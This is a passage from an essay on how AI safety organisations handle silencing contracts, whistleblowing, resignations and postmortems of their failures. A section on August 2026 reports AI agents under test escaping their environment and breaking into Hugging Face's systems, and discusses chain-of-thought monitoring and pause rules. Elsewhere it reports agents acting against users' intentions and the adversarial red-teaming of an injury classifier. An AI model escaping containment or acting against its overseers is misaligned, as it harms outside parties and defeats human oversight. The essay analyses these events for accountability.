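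In a separate complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they said the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

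### Anthropic's severance terms

Weeks later, LessWrong users reported that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied on the forum in July 2024 that Anthropic had included the clause by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied it to vested equity. He said Anthropic had decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission and was removing the terms. He added that people who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

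McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A critic in the discussion under his statement called this "a straightforward lie", saying the agreements they had seen plainly forbade any mention. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. So some of the agreements were almost certainly secret, but the exchange doesn't show whether his first wording was careless or misleading.

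| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the clause | Departing staff | Staff offered severance pay, and some staff outside the US |
| What a refusal could cost | Vested equity | Severance pay, where the clause was part of a severance deal |
| Could people mention it? | No | Not under at least some agreements |
| Remedy | Released most former staff | Let people disclose the clause, and promised not to enforce it over safety concerns |
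| What remained | Mutual agreements | Mutual agreements, and the clause where criticism was not about safety |

OpenAI's terms were much harsher, because people could lose something they had already earned. But Anthropic's remedy was narrower in one respect. A former employee who thinks the company is badly managed has to decide whether that counts as a safety concern, and a cautious one might say nothing.

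### What Epoch AI could not tell its mathematicians

Contracts can also silence an organisation's partners. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the work.

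A contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch had not told many contributors about the funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know that OpenAI would have privileged access to the problems. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. Some mathematicians might have objected to giving OpenAI a competitive advantage, and others to the risk that their work would help advance AI capabilities.

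Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had stopped Epoch from naming its funder or revealing that OpenAI could see much of the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically or said which company. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said Epoch would now try to tell them at the start about funding, access to data and intended uses.

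The access mattered because a company that has the answers could train a model on them. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do so. Epoch was also preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the other 250 or so, that would be a warning sign. But with a true success rate of about 25 per cent on both sets, chance alone could easily produce a sizeable gap:

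1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.13

A gap of less than about 13 percentage points would therefore prove little. The separate set could detect wholesale memorisation but might miss a modest advantage.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent, but Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. The contract was still harmful, because readers of the December result had to wonder about an arrangement that Epoch could have explained in a sentence in November.

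METR handled a similar restriction better. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Readers could decide how much to trust the report, though they couldn't see what an unrestricted version would have contained.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. By late 2026, the companies and lawmakers had only partly met the letter's four requests.

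| Request to AI companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, by the companies' own choice |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met; California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel |
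| Let staff raise concerns in public, while protecting trade secrets | Depends on the employer's tolerance |
| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met |

The last request is the most demanding because it would let an employee decide when a company's internal procedures had failed, and a mistaken employee could release dangerous information. But if the company refuses it altogether, staff have no protected way to tell the public when the board and the regulator both ignore them.

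OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic later published its whistleblowing policy. Recruits can compare the published rules before they join, and lawyers can look for gaps in them. Under such a policy, the company still investigates itself, and staff may doubt that it will keep its word in a dispute.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues think this uncertainty itself discourages other employees from speaking up.

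### What the law protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first of these protections to become law in California, where the largest AI companies are based. It bars developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable models) from using a policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and from punishing them for doing so. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the reports must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem, so telling a newspaper or posting on social media does not qualify.

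LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. Any employee can safely report a violation of the law. But only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The danger must also threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not know which tier applies until a court decides.

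Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officers and directors receive a quarterly summary of the reports, unless a report accuses them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and that covered employees can sue for damages over retaliation.

Earlier drafts would have protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late amendments. The omission is large because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

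Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps nationwide. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

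The bill has not passed. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

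The first draft of a House package contained its own whistleblower protections, but would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the package's backers hoped for a floor vote in December. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are part of California's labour code and might survive, depending on the package's final wording.

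### Whom the rules leave out

These legal protections do little for staff of small nonprofits. MIRI, Redwood and Epoch don't train frontier models, so SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier developers. General California law protects employees of any organisation who report a legal violation, and another state law stops employers from using exit agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. But donors most need to hear from former staff when a charity pursues a hopeless research plan, keeps its failure quiet or pays a departing researcher not to mention it, and none of these is illegal.

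The federal bill covers contractors, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could still miss evaluators contracted to test frontier models, who may see a dangerous result before anyone else outside the developer does. In the same analysis, they say the bill could leave out employees who report violations of state AI law. Gitau and his colleagues support the bill and published their suggestions through AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers.

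In a charity of ten people, colleagues could probably guess who had used an internal anonymous channel. Staff would need somebody outside to receive reports from many groups, roughly as confidential reporting works in aviation. A small group can also, more easily, stop using non-disparagement clauses and say so on its website. Former staff could then point to the statement if anyone asked why they had said nothing.

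### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the safety work was real but not enough to withstand the pressure on it, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

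Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its equity vests after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This answers the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are advertising, at least in Anthropic's case. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

Under OpenAI's contract, Kokotajlo risked losing what he had already earned because he would not promise silence. Coxon lost equity because he left early, and would have lost it even if he had gone quietly. SB 53 would have been little use to Coxon either, since he was addressing the public and did not allege a specific violation. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

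Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he also said that Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon had resigned, but Hubinger stayed, and he apparently did not need to leave before making a more damaging admission about the state of the research than Coxon had.

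People disagree about whether resigning in public helps. The LessWrong post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* prompted a debate about whether worried employees should stay, refuse harmful work and make the company fire them. One commenter doubted that the company would fire them, since it could sideline them instead and avoid creating a martyr. The commenter saw advantages in protesting as a current employee but thought quitting loudly was probably more effective, and gave Coxon as an example.

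Others worried about who would replace the people who left. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, and 100 of them resign. If only 10 per cent of their replacements take it seriously, the number who do falls to 210. The company works almost as fast, and fewer people inside it are likely to object. The reply on the forum was that this leaves out what someone could achieve outside the company with the same effort. Kokotajlo's departure, for instance, helped free hundreds of former colleagues from a contract they had not managed to change while they worked there.

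Coxon's tweet drew more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Employees at several companies urged their executives to pause, Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. That Saturday, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

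It is much harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. William Saunders had told a Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in February 2026, but neither had nearly the same effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, credits the timing, since a summer of alarming incidents and rapid progress had already made the public more receptive. If that is right, the next researcher to resign over safety may get much less attention for the same sacrifice.

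## How have the groups examined their own failures?

Several groups have used their internal records to write postmortems of their failures. Outsiders can infer from a resignation that somebody was unhappy, but they usually lack the records that would explain what went wrong. The best postmortems describe failed research frankly, though nearly all are vague about who made the decisions.

Five things make a postmortem useful to people outside the group:

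1. Readers learn what the organisation believed when it made the decision. Otherwise they can't tell a foolish bet from a sensible one that lost.
2. They learn who decided, and how. A lesson about "communication" is little use if the real problem was that one person ignored three warnings.
3. They learn roughly what the failure cost in money, time or damage.
4. The organisation names changes that somebody can later check. "We will communicate better" is hard to check, but "we will publish our budget every January" is easy.
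5. Somebody independent took part, meaning a person whose job, grants and friendships did not depend on the result.

A group could pass all five tests and still be wrong about why it failed, but other people would then have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2021 Redwood set out to build a system that would continue a story without ever describing an injury. Redwood wanted to practise making an AI avoid, with extreme reliability, a disaster that people can recognise but can't easily define in a formula.

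The system had two parts. A language model that had learned from fan fiction proposed a continuation, and a second program, the classifier, estimated the chance that the continuation described an injury. The classifier rejected anything above a very low threshold. Random testing is a slow way to check such a system. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million tries, a researcher would need about three million tries without a failure:

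0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

Redwood used adversarial training, deliberately looking for a system's failures and then training the system on them. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier passed as harmless, with the help of software that highlighted important words and suggested replacements. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, presented the task as a testbed for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

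Redwood Research admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022) that it had fallen well short of its aim. Contractors took about twice as long to fool the retrained classifier, but it failed as often as before on random stories and still made blatant mistakes. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance that this described an injury at 0.10 per cent.

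Redwood's team also regretted the tone of its first post about the results, from May 2022, and added a warning to it. The post had overstated the benefit of Redwood's software, saying that it let contractors find a failure every 13 minutes for about $8, roughly 1,000 times cheaper than before. A reader objected that this compared the contractors with random sampling, where only about one continuation in 33,000 was a failure, and that the fair comparison was with contractors who didn't have the software. Redwood agreed, and reported that the software made contractors about twice as fast.

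Redwood gave three main reasons for the failure. It had told contractors to get the lowest score they could from the classifier, so they wrote borderline passages and the classifier got little practice on obvious ones. It had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software. Contractors could therefore reuse the same tricks, and the classifier may have learned to spot signs of their rewriting rather than injuries.

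The third reason was a flaw in the task itself. A classifier could fail because it was too weak to understand the story. Using a bigger model would have improved the results but taught Redwood little about alignment. The team thought it should have chosen a task where only a competent AI could cause the disaster. This is the most valuable part of the account because the team criticised its choice of project as well as its execution.

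Redwood was careful not to claim that adversarial training can't work, since its own mistakes might explain the result. Another group could still use Redwood's account to avoid those mistakes, but nobody can use MIRI's 2020 statement about its failed programme in the same way.

The team did not explain who had chosen the task, how much the project had cost, or how likely it had initially thought success was. The last omission became important when one critic called the failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to protect image classifiers against similar attacks. Thomas thought that earlier research on text was a better comparison, and recalled that a model from Meta had seemed much less robust than Redwood's. The critic's case would be much stronger if Redwood had put its chance of success at 70 per cent in 2021 than if it had put it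 at 10 per cent and knowingly taken a long shot.

Several people outside Redwood commented on a draft, including Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had recently left the Future of Humanity Institute. At the time, Karnofsky helped run Redwood's main funder and Steinhardt advised Redwood. They were well qualified to find errors, but their comments hardly amounted to an independent review.

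Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check, because making all the changes it recommended would have meant starting over. By the following March, critics understood that it had largely dropped adversarial training, a change they could notice because Redwood had published its plan.

Redwood's candour had mixed results. One reader later praised the post for its honesty and thought Redwood had not similarly overstated its results since, but Omega linked to the post in its 2023 critique. A group that wants to avoid giving its critics evidence has a reason to write nothing, although this failure was already fairly clear from the published paper.

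Redwood's leaders were slower to discuss the organisation than the project. About six months after the account of the classifier, Thomas admitted in a forum reply to Omega that Redwood had grown too fast. In the same discussion he wrote that Redwood expected most of its value to come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far. This was fairly frank for a chief executive, but a donor would have had to read a long comment thread to find it.

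### The Future of Humanity Institute's last report

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there almost from the start, wrote a history of the institute with help from former colleagues, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warned that it was his own perspective and would be neither complete nor unbiased.

Sandberg mostly blamed the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. He wrote of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator had jokingly invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails that FHI's staff had to read and write before they could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Researchers left, and FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy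 gave it in 2018.

His section on FHI's failures is three paragraphs long, in a document of more than 90 pages, many of them photographs. He wrote that the institute had put too little effort into university politics, made several serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 staff. These are real admissions about management, but he did not connect any of them to a date, a decision or a person.

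The journalist Tom Ough identified some of the missteps in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI's staff had annoyed the faculty by using Gmail instead of Outlook and by travelling without risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

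Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and its staff from other subjects far outnumbered its philosophers.

It is hard to say how much each side was to blame. The Global Priorities Institute, another institute concerned with the long-term future, was still operating under the same faculty when FHI closed, so the rules alone do not seem to explain the closure. But that institute was closer to ordinary academic philosophy and probably came into conflict with the rules less often. Oxford gave Ough only a short, general statement about reviewing its research structures. According to Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

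FHI's leaders had received a much more specific diagnosis years earlier, in a letter Cotton-Barratt wrote to Bostrom when he resigned in August 2021. He shared the letter with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to invest in communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had hurt the institute.

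Cotton-Barratt had hoped the letter would help FHI to improve. He had not sent it to the faculty, but it reached them. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. His estimate cannot be checked, but honest criticism can do damage when an opponent gets hold of it. Sandberg published a milder version of the same diagnosis in 2024, but by then FHI had closed and could not act on it.

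Sandberg's account of the final years does not mention the letter or the attempts to save FHI. Ough reports that senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university altogether. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking the move to Physics. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Anyone planning a similar institute would learn a lot from what FHI's leaders thought of these options at the time.

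The account also omits that the university suspended and investigated Bostrom in 2023, after an offensive email he had sent in 1996 was published. Bostrom had apologised and repudiated the email. The university told him that it did not consider him a racist, and he says it also told him that the matter had nothing to do with the closure. A short factual paragraph would have been fairer to him, because readers who know about the episode may assume that it was the real reason for the closure.

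Nobody independent appears to have had a formal role in Sandberg's account. Oxford's repository lists the peer-review status of Future of Humanity Institute (2024) as "Reviewed (other)" and does not name the reviewers. Ough was more independent, although his article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Coefficient Giving, which, under its former name, was FHI's most important funder.

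### The reports of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Six weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its findings, and METR and Redwood published a joint investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the joint investigation at 91. Anthropic also published a post that month about incidents in its own tests.

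OpenAI admitted that its staff had missed warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated this as the main news. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen some of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how far it had gone, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

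OpenAI was much less clear about the decision that did most to let this happen, which was not to use its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads the reasoning an AI model writes out before it acts and alerts staff to anything dangerous. OpenAI had already used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI said it ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do. That is a good reason not to block the models' actions, but a much weaker one for not monitoring them. The summary does not record who left the monitoring out or whether anyone objected.

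OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about this incident, which made the incident easier to detect. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches a different kind of misbehaviour that its designers had not seen.

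The changes are the strongest part of the summary. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An auditor could check the 30-minute rule by comparing the time of each alert with the time of each pause, but the public can't because only OpenAI has the records.

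The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the joint one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist, working under contract to METR. They took no payment, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand complete transcripts of the agents' actions. OpenAI also let them use its models at unusually high volume to analyse the transcripts quickly.

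The investigators had generous access compared with the cases above, where nobody from outside appears to have seen the original records. But they looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt (2026) called the period that OpenAI had "defined as in-scope". The warnings in late May came too early to be included, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes were also out of scope. Outsiders could therefore study the agents' actions, but only OpenAI examined those of its managers.

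OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the joint report. To limit the damage this could do, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI could not stop them from describing the general terms of the arrangement. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

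They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The two documents mostly address different questions, though a reader who sees them side by side may take one as confirmation of the other.

Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent", but a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for having an independent investigation. The commenter wrote that OpenAI should instead offer the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and that if companies refused, the law should require it after serious incidents.

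Both views are reasonable. The investigators could publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which the company did not have to allow. But OpenAI chose the questions, which did not include the most awkward ones for its leaders. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already shown that companies will share sensitive material for a wider purpose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their best internal models and a good deal of private information for its May 2026 report on 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions.

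### How the accounts compare

The grades below are for what each organisation published about itself. The OpenAI column covers the company's public summary, and the last row takes the joint investigation into account.

| Test | Redwood, 2022 | FHI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it believed at the time | Partly: its aim and hopes, but no odds | Partly: its stated goals by year, but not its thinking about Oxford | Partly: what leaders did not know in July, but not why the tests lacked monitoring |
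| Who decided, and how | No | No | No: only unnamed teams and "leaders" |
| Size of the cost | No | Partly: lost staff and an unspent grant, with no total | Partly: the extent of the breach and delays to research, with no sum |
| Changes someone can check | Yes: specific changes of method, without dates | No: advice for other institutes | Yes, but mostly only from inside |
| Someone independent took part | No: outsiders commented on a draft | No: former colleagues contributed | Partly: outsiders studied the agents, not the management |

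All three fail the second test. Leaving out names is reasonable because people are more willing to describe their mistakes if they don't expect punishment, which is why many software companies write "blameless" postmortems. But a group can describe a decision without naming the person who made it. OpenAI could have written that the person in charge of the tests approved them without monitoring because it would have taken a week to install, if that was what happened. Readers would then know whether the company needed better software, more time or a different rule about who approves tests.

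The groups also usually leave out how much work a project took, even though this is often the easiest thing to find out. Redwood must have known roughly how many people worked on the classifier and for how long. Three people working for six months and ten people working for a year and a half may learn the same technical lesson, but the second project took ten times as much work, and a donor would be much more worried about how that group decides when to stop.

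None of the three organisations published a forecast made before the failure. This is the hardest gap to fill afterwards, because they can't reconstruct a probability that nobody wrote down. Redwood and OpenAI could still use old emails to work out who made a decision.

### Are failed projects easier to admit?

Redwood wrote about its classifier within months but discussed its management only after anonymous critics did. Other groups' admissions have followed a similar pattern.

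| Admission | What had failed | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020 | A research programme | No known outside pressure |
| Redwood, September 2022 | A research project | Readers' comments on its first post |
| Redwood, March 2023 | Growth and management | An anonymous critique |
| FHI, 2024 | Relations with its university | The institute's closure |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A contract and what it told contributors | A contractor's public complaint |
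| OpenAI, 2026 | Its response to warnings | A break-in that another company had disclosed |

The groups made the two admissions about research under little or no outside pressure, but they made the four about management after somebody else had exposed the problem or after it was too late to fix. Six cases prove very little, but the pattern has an obvious explanation. People expect some research to fail, so admitting a failed project does a group little harm and can even make the group look rigorous, while an admission about management reflects badly on the people who decide what the group publishes.

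Failed strategies are harder to classify. MIRI later concluded that alignment research as a whole had gone too slowly, a far larger admission than Redwood's about one project, but it blamed much of this on the difficulty of the problem. The admission would be a clearer counterexample if MIRI had said which of its own choices it would now make differently. Paul Christiano's 2023 review of his work on human feedback discussed his strategy in detail but mostly defended it.

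Organisations close to the field provide better counterexamples. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism all keep public pages listing their mistakes, and many of the entries are not about research. 80,000 Hours regrets the strategic mistake of letting people associate it too closely with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. The Centre for Effective Altruism has admitted to taking on more projects than it could run well.

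GiveWell's page includes an admission about its leaders' conduct. In 2007 its founders, one of them Karnofsky, promoted GiveWell on other websites without properly disclosing who they were. After users of one site exposed them, GiveWell apologised, told its donors, and published the penalties its board imposed, along with a recording of the board meeting. The admission followed public exposure, but GiveWell has kept it on the page for years after most people stopped asking about it.

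A permanent page listing an organisation's mistakes makes small admissions routine, so each new one attracts less attention than a single dramatic confession would. However, readers can't tell whether a short list means few mistakes or little candour, a problem that a postmortem of a known failure doesn't have.

The *Retrospective* on the start-up AISafety.com went further in one respect by admitting the failure of the whole organisation, which its full title calls a "failed alignment startup". Like FHI, the failed start-up had less to protect than a charity that still needs donations.

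Nobody has counted how many failures groups never mention, and the published ones could give a very misleading picture. Suppose a group has five failed projects and five management failures, but admits only three of the failed projects and one of the management failures. Outsiders may conclude that the group is well run but attempts difficult research. A donor who believed this would give the group more money for research, when its real problem might be how it chooses projects and supervises staff.

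## What would open reflection on failure require?

A donor can avoid being misled in this way only if groups routinely examine their own failures instead of waiting for a critic or journalist to do it. Safety groups could adapt practices from other fields: decision records, confidential reporting, independent investigation, structured debriefs, and a duty to respond to the findings. The evidence for these practices is uneven, and most of it comes from fields with far more people and more than one main source of funding.

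### Decision records

People who know how something turned out tend to think that outcome was always likely. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a paper first published in 1975 and reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

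| Ending | Average estimate, students told no ending | Average estimate, students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two psychotherapy cases. In every one, students gave an ending a higher probability if he had told them it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing the ending roughly doubled its odds. Applied to a research project, this means that someone who would have put the chance of failure at 30 per cent beforehand might put it at 46 per cent afterwards:

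0.3 / 0.7 × 1.96 ≈ 0.84

0.84 / (1 + 0.84) ≈ 0.46

The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A person investigating a failed project may likewise seize on one early warning that, at the time, was one of many doubts about different things.

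In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still overestimated how much they would have known, so telling a reviewer to ignore the result is not enough.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public list of replications, records one success with 890 people in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also reproduced the effect, both when they compared the same people's judgements before and after learning the outcome and when they compared different people's judgements. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's measurement of its size is unreliable.

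A dated forecast corrects only part of hindsight bias. Psychologists divide the bias into a distorted memory of one's earlier judgement, a feeling that the result was inevitable, and a feeling that one could have foreseen it. These can occur separately, according to *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*. A written forecast corrects the memory, but a reader who sees that a group's leaders gave a project a 60 per cent chance of success may still feel that the leaders ought to have known better. To judge that fairly, the reader also needs the evidence and objections the leaders had at the time.

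In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo proposes something close to a decision record, but written by individuals. They would publish the beliefs behind a complicated decision, and later either admit that events had disproved those beliefs or announce that the decision now rested on something else. He thinks group statements tend to become "accountability sinks", which no particular person has to defend. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, Anthropic's employees and the wider field could have responded properly when it began to do so.

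Ngo also wants people to choose as if they were choosing for many others, partly because others will copy them or reason the same way. A good question to put in a decision record would be "What if the other companies decide this too?" That question would have made it harder for safety researchers to excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it.

He says readers can hold him to the standard that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it. This states his values clearly but is a poor test, because it has no date and people will disagree about who has integrity. Anyone could check a duller statement, such as "By June 2028, two groups outside ours will have used this result."

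In a small field, a junior researcher who publishes a list of their mistaken beliefs may spend years applying to the same few employers, who can all read it. It would be fairer for the people who make the decisions to publish first. A group could also have one named leader sign each record, which would address most of Ngo's worry about group statements.

Some records will have to stay private for a while, and a group could quietly discard the embarrassing ones. It can guard against this by publishing a fingerprint of each record on the day it is written. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the document, and changing even one letter produces a different string. When the group releases the record years later, anyone can run the program again and check whether the strings match. The group should also number the records, since otherwise it could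 write three contradictory forecasts and release only the one that came true.

### Confidential reporting

Leaders write decision records, but junior staff are often the first to notice that something is wrong. In April 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, set up a voluntary programme for reporting such problems. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, it then decided that people would report more if the space agency NASA received the reports instead, because this would keep everyone involved anonymous. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked this way since April 1976.

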